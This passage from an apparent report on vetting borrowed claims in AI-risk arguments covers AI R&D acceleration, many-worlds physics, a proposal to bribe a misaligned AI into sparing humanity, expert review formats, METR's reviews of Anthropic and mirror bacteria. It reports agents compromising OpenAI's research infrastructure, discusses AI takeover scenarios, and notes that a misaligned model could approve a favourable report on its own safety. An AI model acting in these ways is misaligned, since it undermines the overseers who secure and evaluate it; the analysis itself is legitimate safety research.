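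A square root is a softer bottleneck than a harmonic mean, because more labour always helps, whereas with a harmonic mean it could at most double the rate at which algorithms improve. An increase of 2 to 3 times would therefore be evidence against the harmonic mean, but Cotra's estimate is too uncertain to settle this. The answer matters because, Cotra says, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, while a hard limit on computing power would stop the acceleration much sooner. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

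None of this is evidence of explosive growth in the wider economy. AI researchers can run many of their experiments in a data centre, but drug trials need patients and power stations need builders. Decades of progress in computing didn't speed up the economy, and AI might not either.

### Danger without a boom

Some arguments fail the removal test because they need explosive growth. One is the hope that everyone alive could become as rich as Bill Gates within 50 years. Another is the fear that whichever country automates first will quickly dominate the rest. A country growing at 30% a year doubles in size relative to one growing at 3% in about three years. If it instead grew at 5.3%, the AI experts' figure for rapid progress, and its rival grew at 2.5%, the same doubling would take about 26 years, which would give the rival time to catch up.

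Cotra's 2020 forecast also depends on explosive growth, because she defines "transformative" AI by its effect on economic growth. If bottlenecks kept growth at 4%, no AI system would count as transformative by that definition, even one that could overthrow a government.

The argument that humans could lose control of AI doesn't depend on faster economic growth, since none of Carlsmith's six premises is about growth. They require systems that are very good at research, strategy and persuasion, and such systems could exist inside a company long before hospitals and builders had learned to use them. A shortage of electricians, for example, would slow the economy without stopping an AI system from breaking into other computers.

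The people closest to this research already treat progress inside AI companies as the source of danger. OpenAI wrote in September that it could not assume safety work would keep pace. In July it had temporarily shut down a service used for training after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for voluntary slowdowns by companies and mandatory safety rules. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

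Bottlenecks do offer one kind of protection. To do without people, an AI system would need machines to run its power stations and chip factories. If physical work is slow to automate, AI systems will depend on people for longer, and people will have more time to notice and correct problems. How long this protection lasts depends on how soon the necessary robots and factories are built, and growth of 5% a year could be enough to build them.

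## Quantum mechanics: does the many-worlds interpretation bear on AI risk?

In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts about quantum mechanics, the physics of atoms and light. He argued that the many-worlds interpretation is clearly correct. In this interpretation, every possible outcome of a measurement happens, each in its own branch of reality.

Several readers, including Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, asked Yudkowsky why he was writing so much about physics. One of his reasons, he answered in *The Dilemma* (2008), was to show that good reasoning can go further than ordinary scientific practice. No experiment has separated many-worlds from its main rivals, so scientific practice lets physicists leave the question open. Yudkowsky thought a good Bayesian, who gives each theory a probability and starts out favouring simpler ones, would already have settled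 on many-worlds, and that physicists who hadn't were failing a test of reasoning. He also thought the way people had misread quantum mechanics held many other lessons, according to *[SEQ RERUN] Why Quantum?*, which summarises his post of 4 June 2008.

*The Dilemma* opens with a comment from a reader who was convinced by the series but uneasy about suddenly understanding what "genius quantum physicists still can't". The comment delighted Yudkowsky, but the unease was reasonable. If physicists really are failing an easy test, readers have a reason to trust Yudkowsky over experts on other subjects, including AI, but they have a reason for caution if the test isn't easy.

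### One photon and two paths

Quantum mechanics gives every possible arrangement of things a number called an amplitude, which can be negative or involve i, the square root of −1. Under the Born rule, the probability of finding an arrangement is the square of the size of its amplitude. If an arrangement can come about in two ways, you add the two amplitudes before squaring.

A half-silvered mirror reflects half the light that hits it and lets the rest through. When a single photon, the smallest unit of light, hits the mirror, its amplitude splits between two paths. Each part is 1/√2 times the original, so the probability of finding the photon on each path is (1/√2)², or one half. Reflection from the front of the mirror flips the amplitude's sign. In an interferometer, one half-silvered mirror splits the amplitude between paths A and B, and another recombines the paths in front of two detectors.

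| | Amplitude at detector 1 | Amplitude at detector 2 |
|---|---|---|
| By path A | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| By path B | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Total | 1 | 0 |
| Probability | 100% | 0% |

The photon always arrives at detector 1. If you block path A, only the second row is left. Half the photons hit the block, a quarter reach detector 1 and a quarter reach detector 2, where none arrived before. This makes no sense if each photon takes one path and we don't know which, because a photon on path B never meets the block. Physicists say the photon was in a superposition of the two paths.

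If a sensor records which path the photon takes without blocking it, the cancellation disappears and each detector fires half the time. The traditional explanation is that measurement makes the superposition "collapse" into one outcome. But *a new intro to quantum physics with the math fixed*, by a physicist with a doctorate in computational quantum chemistry, shows that the calculation gives the same result without collapse. "Detector 2 fires and the sensor recorded A" is a different arrangement from "detector 2 fires and the sensor recorded B", so their amplitudes don't add. Each has a probability of a quarter, so the total probability that detector 2 fires is a half.

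In 1957 the physicist Hugh Everett proposed treating everything else the same way. The person who reads the sensor joins the superposition, so one version of them sees A and another sees B. Later work on decoherence explained why the two versions never notice each other. Air, light and everything else nearby quickly carry away traces of the difference, after which the branches can't cancel or reinforce each other in practice. In *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation Has Many Problems*, Ball compares this to shaken salad dressing gradually separating into oil and vinegar.

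### What the reviewers found

In 2012 a reader of Yudkowsky's series asked on Physics Stack Exchange what errors someone would learn from it. One answer pointed out that Yudkowsky multiplies the amplitude by i at each mirror, when the correct factor is −1. The physicist Ron Maimon skimmed most of the posts and found "no glaring errors", but thought them far too long for the insight they offered. Maimon already favoured many-worlds. One participant in the discussion that prompted the question had wanted a reviewer who did, so that disagreement about interpretation wouldn't bias the verdict on the physics.

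These reviewers caught the smaller mistake. According to the later *new intro*, some beam splitters do multiply by i, and many textbooks use them. The serious error was leaving out the factor of 1/√2, which makes the total probability grow at every split. Yudkowsky rescales the results at the end so that the probabilities add up to 100%, and this gives the right answer for the basic interferometer. It fails if you put a third detector in path A, because his rules then give each detector a one-third probability, when the correct figures are 50% for the new detector and 25% for each of the others.

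A reader had pointed out the missing factor in the comments more than ten years before that review, but nobody had fixed the text. A footnote replaced i with −1, but it applied the change to both sides of the mirror, which the reviewer thought was worse than the original. A defender replied that Yudkowsky wanted to leave intelligent non-physicists less confused, not to write a textbook, and that his account of superposition and how amplitudes cancel does that reasonably well.

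Another reader searched the whole series for technical errors and reported only one, a claim that a quantum state can spread out but never become more concentrated. It can do both, because the laws work equally well backwards. The textbook physics therefore largely held up as a description, though not as a set of rules for calculating.

### Does many-worlds clearly win?

Collapse is a strange law because it is sudden and random, it acts instantly across any distance, and nobody has said exactly what counts as a measurement. Many-worlds removes collapse and adds nothing to the equations. The physicist David Deutsch says it is no more an "interpretation" of quantum mechanics than dinosaurs are an interpretation of the fossil record. The number of worlds isn't an objection, because a theory's simplicity depends on how few laws it needs. Astronomers didn't reject other galaxies for being too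 numerous. Ball, who thinks many-worlds is incoherent, agrees that distaste for the extra worlds is no reason to reject it.

The main difficulty is probability. Suppose measuring an atom gives "up" 70% of the time and "down" 30% of the time. If both results happen every time, it is hard to say what has a probability of 70%. Counting one world for each result would give each a probability of 50%, which is wrong.

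Deutsch and the philosopher David Wallace tried to derive the Born rule, which treats squared amplitudes as probabilities, from decision theory. They argued that a rational person who expects to branch should bet according to the rule. Critics ask why anyone should care less about a future self in a low-amplitude branch, since that self will feel just as real. The philosopher David Papineau suggested in 1996 that believers in many-worlds could simply assume the rule, because nobody has a good justification for letting ordinary probabilities guide decisions either. This fairly answers the charge that many-worlds is uniquely unable to justify its use of probabilities, but a theory that has to assume the Born rule loses some of the simplicity that was supposed to make it clearly better than its rivals.

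Ball's more radical objection is that many-worlds destroys the idea of a self. He imagines Alice, who goes to sleep before a quantum coin toss and wakes beside a chest that holds either her winnings or nothing. Beforehand, she can say that she has a 50% chance of waking beside an empty chest. But one future Alice certainly will, so she could just as truthfully say that the chance is 100%. The example shows that "I" becomes ambiguous when people branch. But "I" would be equally ambiguous if a machine copied Alice in a single world, and that ambiguity wouldn't make the machine impossible.

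Yudkowsky also compared many-worlds mainly with collapse, but it has other rivals. In one, particles always have definite positions and a wave guides them. In another, the amplitudes describe an observer's expectations instead of the world itself. Carlton Caves, Christopher Fuchs and Rüdiger Schack, who developed a view of the second kind, are among the most committed Bayesians in physics. They reject many-worlds, which counts against the claim that Bayesian reasoning leads directly to it.

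Proponents such as Deutsch compare people who don't accept many-worlds to those who resisted Copernicus. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson disputes the comparison in *Why Many-Worlds is not like Copernicanism*. One difference is that astronomers eventually made observations the old system couldn't explain, such as the phases of Venus, while no such result supports many-worlds. The physicist behind the corrected introduction says most colleagues are agnostic and use whichever approach makes the calculation easiest. Many-worlds is a serious contender, but the evidence falls well short of showing that it is "clearly correct".

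### Paying an AI from another branch

One argument about AI risk does use the branches. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes that people who succeed in aligning AI should pay the AIs that spare humanity where alignment fails. The plan works like this:

1. People who succeed will have vast resources. They use some of them to simulate societies on the verge of building powerful AI, so convincingly that a young AI can't tell the simulation from reality.
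2. If an AI takes over in a simulation and then binds itself never to harm the humans on Earth, the simulators give it 10 planets in the real universe.
3. An AI that takes over in reality can't be sure that it is real. Sparing Earth costs it one planet if it is, and earns it 10 if it isn't.

If q is the AI's probability of being in such a simulation, sparing Earth is the better choice when 10q is greater than 1 − q, or q is above about 9%. The AI has to commit to sparing Earth before it is clever enough to tell whether it is in a simulation.

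Soares, who had already written an essay against hopes of this kind, replied that the simulations make no difference. An AI that wants as many planets as possible, and counts those in every branch, cares about the total number offered. A million simulated AIs with 10 planets each are worth the same to it as one AI with 10 million planets. Matolcsi agreed, but doubted that the first AI to take over would reason so consistently. With or without simulations, the number of planets needed to persuade the AI depends on how much weight (squared amplitude) the successful branches have.

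| Weight of branches where alignment succeeds | Total payment needed for each planet spared |
|---|---|
| 50% | More than 1 planet |
| 20% | More than 4 planets |
| 1 in a billion | More than about a billion planets |
| 1 in 2^75 | More than about 4 × 10^22 planets |

A billion planets would be a tiny part of what a civilisation could reach. But leaving people alone might also slow the AI down. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year's delay makes about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe permanently unreachable. If only a billionth of the branches succeed, compensating the AI for one year would take a fifth of everything people in those branches own. In the last row, Soares says, the survivors could offer everything they have and still struggle to get a single star in return.

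### Chance or ignorance

Suppose somebody gives humanity a 20% chance of aligning AI. This may mean that the outcome depends on quantum events that haven't happened yet, in which case about 20% of branches succeed and can provide the resources required. Or it may mean that something already fixed, such as how hard alignment is, decides the outcome, and the person is 20% confident that it favours us. The difficulty of alignment is the same in every branch, just as the factors of a large number are. If alignment is too hard for us, we fail in nearly all branches, and hardly anyone is left to provide those resources.

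Insurers have the same problem. They can cover house fires because most houses don't burn in the same year, but they can't cover a disaster that destroys every house at once. Soares thinks AI failures are mostly like that disaster, and that "whether we win or lose from the current board position is grossly overdetermined".

Matolcsi answered that the branches could have split off 50 or 200 years ago, in which case they would contain different people and perhaps better institutions. Soares accepted that more of these branches would succeed, but thought they would also have far more doomed civilisations to rescue and less reason to choose ours.

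Matolcsi also argued against the figure of 1 in 2^75. Soares works on AI safety, so he presumably thinks one person's work can make some difference. Quantum events affect who is born and who falls ill. If a single researcher's existence lowers the risk by even one part in 10 billion, then quantum luck can change the odds by that much, which is vastly more than 1 in 2^75. Soares replied that he had meant the figure to apply to people in the last moments before an AI kills them. His tentative best guess was that saving a doomed Earth from 2024 onwards would still take more than 75 lucky coincidences.

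The researcher's example makes odds of 1 in 2^75 hard to believe for any starting point decades in the past. But even at odds of one in 10 billion, a year's delay under the bargain would take twice the resources that the successful branches own.

The two men then tried to agree on a bet for a panel of judges to settle, and Soares dropped one of his objections along the way. He had argued that survivors would waste most of their payments on imaginary AIs because they couldn't know which AIs had really arisen in other branches. Matolcsi persuaded him that simulators could find real examples by watching for alien civilisations about to make the same mistake. Soares still expected most of the buyers to be aliens with their own purposes, and the result to be "weird rather than nice".

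The deal also depends on people in the far future handing over planets, which nobody today can force them to do, and other AIs might offer more for something else. Matolcsi himself warns that an AI might ignore the idea, or kill many people while taking over. The amounts offered assume that the AI values planets in other branches in proportion to squared amplitude, an assumption that depends on the unsolved problem of probability in many-worlds. An AI that cared only about its own branch would gain nothing from planets in another.

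The bargain is weaker without many-worlds, but still possible. It could influence an AI that wonders whether it is in a simulation as long as there is some chance that the simulators exist, and aliens in our own universe could also reward the AI for sparing people. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* lists rewards from aliens or more distant parties among the reasons a misaligned AI might keep people alive, along with the simpler possibility that it cares about them a little. Many-worlds adds some assurance that successful humans exist somewhere, but that assurance matters little if their branches have almost no weight.

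### Penrose's quantum mind

People who aren't worried about AI risk have borrowed from quantum mechanics too. The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that no computer can understand as people do. He starts from Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Human mathematicians can see that the statement is true, Penrose says, so they aren't following a set of rules. Since computers can simulate all known physics, he concludes that the brain must use physics we don't yet know, and he looks for it in the collapse of quantum states. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he proposed that this collapse happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells.

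Most logicians reject Penrose's step from Gödel. Unless we know the rules are consistent, we can't see that the unprovable statement is true, and nobody knows this about whatever rules might describe a mathematician's thinking. Ordinary quantum effects wouldn't be enough for Penrose, because an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though sometimes very slowly. He needs the collapse to do something that no computer can calculate.

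In 2000 Max Tegmark calculated how long a superposition could last in a brain. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, so a neuron that was both firing and not firing would have a million ions in two places at once. A single water molecule or ion that bounces off any one of them carries away a trace of that ion's position, which is enough to separate the branches. With so many ions in warm, crowded fluid, Tegmark estimated that the superposition would last about 10^-20 seconds. For microtubules, he estimated about 10^-13 seconds. Thinking takes between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, so even the longer estimate is at least 10 billion times shorter than the time thinking takes.

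Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed the wrong model. In theirs the two superposed positions are much closer together, and correcting for this and other differences gave a decoherence time of 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds. They suggested that ordered water and layers of charge around the microtubules might lengthen this a thousandfold, enough to matter for thought. Their objection about the model is fair, but the thousandfold increase depends on shielding that nobody had shown to work in a living neuron. In 2009 the chemists Laura McKemmish, Jeffrey Reimers and colleagues argued that the proposed changes in the microtubule proteins weren't biologically feasible. Tegmark's calculation makes a quantum computer the size of a neuron very unlikely, though it doesn't rule out every quantum effect in biology.

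Even if Penrose were right, little would follow about safety. A machine that plans and acts well enough can be dangerous without understanding anything as people do. Programs on ordinary chips already write software and prove new theorems, so these abilities don't need quantum effects in microtubules. His argument may still matter for whether a computer could be conscious.

### Risk and trust without many-worlds

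Carlsmith doesn't mention quantum mechanics in any of his six premises, and the main arguments for worry are the same whether there is one world or many. If AI destroys humanity in 10% of branches by weight, the same precautions are worth taking as for an ordinary 10% chance. Anyone who takes comfort in the thought that humanity survives in some branch should, by the same reasoning, agree to a game that Ball describes, in which a quantum device either makes you a billionaire or kills you in your sleep. The physicist Lev Vaidman, who accepts many-worlds, would refuse to play because the branches in which he is dead would have too much weight.

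The case against relying on an AI's goodwill doesn't depend on physics either. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep its promises, since nobody could punish it for breaking them. Matolcsi's plan is meant to supply such a reason, and if the plan fails, the argument is unchanged.

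The many-worlds question matters more for how far to trust Yudkowsky. Scott Alexander, who defends him in *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality*, lists four common criticisms and calls the one about quantum mechanics "potentially the strongest". Yudkowsky had no training in the field, yet he announced that the answer to a question on which specialists disagree was obvious. He may be right, and a respectable minority of physicists agrees with him, but his confidence wasn't justified. This is some reason to discount his confidence about AI, where informed people also disagree. The discount should apply to claims that rest on his judgement, such as how likely catastrophe is, but not to arguments that readers can check for themselves, such as the one in *AGI Ruin* that training can't distinguish between two goals that produce the same behaviour.

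## How specialist checking has been done and how it could become routine

A reader pointed out the missing factor in Yudkowsky's quantum series more than ten years before anyone reviewed the physics properly, but nobody corrected the text. Finding someone who knows the subject is therefore not enough. Somebody also has to choose the reviewer, pay them if necessary, publish the findings and get the author to respond.

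People have checked borrowed claims about AI in at least six ways. The results of all six are public, though interviews are usually published as notes rather than transcripts.

| Format | Example | Who chose the checkers | Main cost | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed review | Economists on Davidson's growth report | Open Philanthropy, which also published the report | The reviewers' time, and Davidson's in replying | Davidson relied less on one argument, and Jones softened one of his |
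| Recorded interview | Physicists on the brain's energy limit | Carlsmith, who was writing the estimate | A conversation and written notes | Doubts went on record, but the physicists' disagreement stayed open |
| Cash prize | Cannell on brain efficiency | Nobody, since anyone could enter | $600 | The organiser became much more sceptical |
| Forum question | Yudkowsky's quantum series | Nobody, since anyone could answer | Nothing | Very little |
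| Journal letters | Evolvable AI in PNAS | The writers volunteered and editors selected | About three months | The dispute became clearer, but neither side gave way |
| Survey | Economists on AI and growth | The Forecasting Research Institute | 560 people's answers over about four months | Economists turned out to disagree more about economics than about AI progress |

The signed reviews worked best because Jones had room to develop his objections, Davidson had to answer them in public, and Jones could then say which answers he accepted. Interviews are quicker, and experts seem more willing to admit in conversation that they don't know something. But they answer only the questions the interviewer thinks of. The physicists Carlsmith interviewed, for example, never discussed the practical limit Cannell cares about. A survey can show how many specialists hold a view, but not whether they have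 noticed the flaw in a particular argument.

### The $250 prize

In April 2023 a reader of the online forum LessWrong offered $250 for an in-depth check of Jake Cannell's technical claims about brain efficiency, such as those about the Landauer limit and the energy lost in wires. The announcement, *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, excluded the question of whether these claims make catastrophe less likely. The organiser thought the claims were important but couldn't assess the physics, so entries would win by taking the argument further than it had gone before, whoever was right.

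The first useful result concerned how Cannell had stated his argument, not the physics. A commenter complained that the four claims Cannell had listed as central never mentioned the brain, and that he kept switching between weaker and stronger versions of his position. Cannell agreed and added two more claims, that the brain is close to the best practical computer that runs on 10 watts and that computer chips are approaching the same frontier.

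Steven Byrnes almost didn't take part, because he thought some of what Cannell wrote about wires was wrong but didn't matter. If an AI as capable as a person used 1,000 times as much power as a brain, he wrote, its electricity would still cost much less per hour than his local minimum wage. (At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, 20 kilowatts costs $3 an hour.) He had in effect applied the removal test. The organiser persuaded him to take part, and in June he published his side of the argument.

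Byrnes argued that the Landauer limit doesn't apply to Cannell's row of tiny wire elements, because passing a signal along needn't merge several possible states into fewer. A signal crosses a chip wire a tenth of a millimetre long in about a trillionth of a second, but in his example the voltage takes about 100 times as long to rise. The voltage therefore rises along the whole wire at once, and the wire's parts never hold different bits that would have to be merged.

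Ege Erdil, who later wrote about evolution and AI with Barnett, suggested looking for a real cable that used less energy than Cannell's supposed minimum, though he doubted that one existed. A commenter called spxtr found one. If you send 1 watt at 5 gigahertz into 100 metres of a particular coaxial cable, about 0.9 watts turns into heat on the way. A standard formula gives the most information that the cable can carry:

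bits per second = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal power / noise power)

With ordinary thermal noise, this comes to about 1.6 × 10^11 bits a second. The heat lost is then about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, whereas Cannell's "theoretical lower bound" was about 10. Since a cable on sale can beat that bound by a factor of more than 100, the bound isn't a law of physics. As spxtr noted, wires in chips do use 10 to 100 femtojoules, but for engineering reasons.

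On 24 July the organiser named Byrnes, Erdil, spxtr and DaemonicSigil as the four winners in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*. DaemonicSigil's post disputed Cannell's figure for the energy needed to erase a bit. The organiser had at first found that post unconvincing because it seemed to rely on exotic reversible computers. The contest had drawn more than 100 detailed comments. Each winner received $150, and Cannell was one of the three people who paid, although the winners had criticised his work.

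By then spxtr had stopped replying to Cannell to avoid repeating the same argument endlessly, but was happy to discuss the physics with other people. In spxtr's view, Yudkowsky had had a similar experience. Yudkowsky had asked why an efficient synapse would need about 10,000 molecules to send one signal. Cannell answered that a synapse also stores and multiplies numbers. Yudkowsky said that this didn't explain the number of molecules, and the two repeated their arguments.

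The organiser tried to bring spxtr back by pointing out that the prize didn't depend on convincing Cannell, or even on being right. This was kind, but it also showed a flaw in the rules, which gave nobody the job of saying that a point was settled. A critic who had made a good argument could only repeat it or leave.

The organiser had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, but finished the contest "much more skeptical". The award post called Cannell's model of wires "likely invalid" and said the claims needed peer review. The contest achieved a lot for $600, but readers still have only a self-described layman's opinion on whether Cannell was right about wires. Paying one more physicist to read the exchange and judge it would have fixed that.

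### Panels, paid reviews and sparring partners

The Forecasting Research Institute tried a more structured argument in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues, which asked 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't to find questions whose answers would change their minds. By the end, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group had moved much towards the other. The answer to one of the best questions they found, which would be known by 2030, was expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

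That result is disappointing if the aim was agreement. However, their views were much closer about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity in that time, and the worried group gave 40%. The two groups disagreed mostly about how soon it might happen, which isn't obvious from the headline numbers.

The Unjournal, a nonprofit, pays specialists a few hundred dollars to review research that is already online, mostly in economics and other social sciences. It publishes the reviews with ratings and invites the authors to reply. A similar process would suit borrowed claims, because many of them appear in blog posts and reports that no journal will send to a referee. Journals do referee some of this work, including Boudry and Friederich's paper on selfish machines, but only when someone writes a full paper.

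Governments can choose the experts too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has an advisory panel whose members come from countries and international bodies. This makes it harder for one company or funder to choose experts who favor it. But the panel advises on a survey of the whole field, so its members are unlikely to spend a week checking one borrowed concept, such as what fitness measures in moths.

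### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are a different kind of check, because they fall within METR's own speciality, testing AI models, and involve no borrowed science. They still show how much the terms of a review matter.

In its first such review, in 2025, METR read an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report and a draft of the company's internal review, sent the company written questions and interviewed key employees. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR said it did not think the February 2026 report adequately supported its conclusion. In May METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, and expected Anthropic to change its public report to match.

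In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that there was little risk of catastrophe from misaligned models. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such damage. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers made small changes after hearing from the company but kept all their conclusions.

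The terms changed that month, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get "employee-like access". It also said that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. With this access METR could see much more, but Anthropic's redactions limited what it could publish in November. METR kept the right to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

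Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outsiders need to see the evidence on whether an AI system might try to seize control. An accountant can audit a company in private because accountants agree on how to do it. Nobody has settled how to measure the risk from an AI system, she argues, so it is too early for "verifying" and "auditing".

Reviewers of borrowed claims mostly don't have this problem, because the evidence about wires, moths and wages is already public. They don't need a company's permission to see or print it.

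### The warning about mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria are a good example of a danger that specialists from several fields checked together. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in left- and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects for the US National Science Foundation, and making mirror bacteria was one of their favourites. Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, reports that everybody there thought it was cool. The foundation then awarded $3 million for work towards mirror cells, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*.

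No immunologist or infectious disease specialist attended the meeting. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist whose biosecurity work Open Philanthropy had begun to fund that year, grew worried that such a bacterium could escape from a laboratory and cause unstoppable infections. He wasn't an expert in all the fields involved, so he started calling people who were.

In February 2022 he described the problem over dinner to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman was troubled and asked ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists he knew to look for a mistake, but none of them found one. He then worked with the chemist Jack Szostak and others to try to make a case that mirror life wouldn't wipe out humanity. From late 2023 they asked experts to falsify the hypothesis that mirror cells would be an existential threat.

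Several people changed their minds. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was not worried at first, because the immune system can make antibodies against any shape. Then he looked at the cells that first detect an invader, before the immune system makes antibodies. Their receptors are themselves left- or right-handed, so they might never detect a mirror bacterium. Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant, was embarrassed that she hadn't seen the danger herself. John Glass, who had spent much of two decades on synthetic cells, said he felt ill as he went through the arguments.

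A warning about mirror bacteria appeared in *Science* in December 2024, accompanied by a 299-page technical report. Sixteen members of national academies and two Nobel laureates helped write the report. Adamala and Glass told other biologists in their own article, *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, that making mirror bacteria wasn't worth the risk.

By spring 2026, UNESCO had recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation had said it would not fund research leading to one, and the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers had issued a brief on the risks. Despite agreement on the goal, scientists disagree about where research should stop. Adamala would stop before anyone makes a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at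 Westlake University in China, thinks mirror ribosomes could produce useful medicines and that a living mirror organism is far beyond present science. In July, Ireland (2026) found in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that preventing mirror life was proving difficult. In November, Glickstein (2026) was still trying, in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, to give governments a common set of facts about mirror life, which scientists might be able to make in ten to 30 years.

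The warning about mirror bacteria could be wrong, and nobody can test how one would behave without making it. Some critics note that certain sugars already occur in both mirror-image forms, even on dangerous microbes, and that the immune system recognises both. Andy Ellington, a synthetic biologist in Texas, puts mirror life at "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. The funding is another reason for care, because Open Philanthropy was already looking for catastrophic biological risks when it paid for Esvelt's research. It also supported the report, according to *Technical report on mirror bacteria feasibility and risks*.

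The assessment is still persuasive because of who changed their minds. Adamala and Glass had careers and grants that gave them strong reason to find a flaw in the argument, and they had the knowledge to find one. Hand's case shows the risk of relying on a quick interview. His first answer was wrong even though the question was about his own field, and a quick interview would have recorded it as an expert's opinion.

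### What AI can check

Software can already do part of the checking. A proof checker, such as Lean, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated assumptions. If someone wrote the expected utility theorem and its proof in Lean, they would have to list completeness as an assumption, which summaries of the coherence argument often left out. Lean could then confirm that the theorem follows from its assumptions, but it cannot determine whether an AI system has complete preferences.

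Language models can look for slips in ordinary calculations. In the cable calculation, for example, spxtr wrote that 94 milliwatts remain after a loss of 10.9 decibels, but the correct figure is 81 milliwatts, or 8.1% of the signal. The difference hardly affects the answer, but a similar slip elsewhere could matter more, and a model can check every number in a long post for less than a dollar. It can also check whether a quotation is accurate and whether a cited paper contains the figure attributed to it.

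It is harder to judge whether an argument is good. For its January 2026 meeting, the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence added AI-written reviews to the human ones, but did not let the AI score papers or decide which to accept. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August goes further in one respect by including a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the report's misalignment assessment.

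Claude's approval of a report on its own safety should count for little, because Claude is hardly independent and a misaligned model would have a reason to approve a favorable report. Its criticisms can still be useful, because people can check whether they are right. AI reviews of borrowed claims should be treated the same way, since models are trained on the same popular accounts of evolution and economics that people read, and may repeat the same mistakes.

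A test with planted errors would show how far to trust models as checkers. The testers would change one step in some of the passages that specialists have approved, then count how many of the changes a model finds and how many sound passages it wrongly flags. The errors have to be new, since models may have read the corrections to old ones. Suppose a model catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 20% of sound claims. If 10 claims in 100 are wrong, it flags 9 of them and 18 of the 90 sound ones. Specialists then have 27 claims to read instead of 100, but one error gets through. That might be acceptable for minor claims, but not for one that a whole argument depends on.

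### A routine that costs about $5,000

A workable routine could combine the signed review, the prize's focus on detail and the mirror biologists' instruction to look for a flaw. The costs below are guesses that assume specialists are paid $150 an hour and an editor $100.

| Step | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| List the claim, the conclusion it supports and any unstated premises | Editor, 5 hours, with the author | $500 |
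| Check arithmetic, quotations and proofs with AI | Editor, 2 hours, and $50 of computing | $250 |
| Get reviews from two specialists who expect different answers | 10 hours each | $3,000 |
| Ask an AI researcher whether the claim applies to AI systems | 5 hours | $750 |
| Publish the reviews, the author's reply and the reviewers' last word | Editor, 5 hours | $500 |

The first step should include the removal test. If the conclusion still holds without the claim, the editor can say so and stop, which saves most of the money. Claims that are both important to the conclusion and open to doubt should be checked first.

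For Cannell's argument, the list might contain the claim that a wire must use about 10 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, with a note that this supports his view that chips have little room to improve, which in turn supports expecting slower progress after machines match the brain. Before sending out the argument, the editor would ask several physicists and chip engineers how likely they thought the claim was, and choose one who thought it probable and one who didn't. Both would answer the same questions: whether the claim is true, how sure they are, and what would change their minds. They wouldn't have to agree, but they would write down together what they still disagreed about, which would have saved spxtr a lot of repetition.

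Each review also needs an expiry date. Two years seems reasonable for claims that involve AI, with an earlier review if someone publishes strong new evidence. A reviewer who returned to Cotra's 2020 forecast in 2022, for example, could have checked her figure for algorithmic progress against two more years of data. Reviewers can check the Landauer limit itself much less often.

Nine such reviews would cost $45,000, or 1.5% of the grant for mirror cells. Finding someone to do the editing year after year is probably a bigger obstacle than money, because a correction gets much less attention than the claim it corrects.

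### Slow, naive or friendly reviewers

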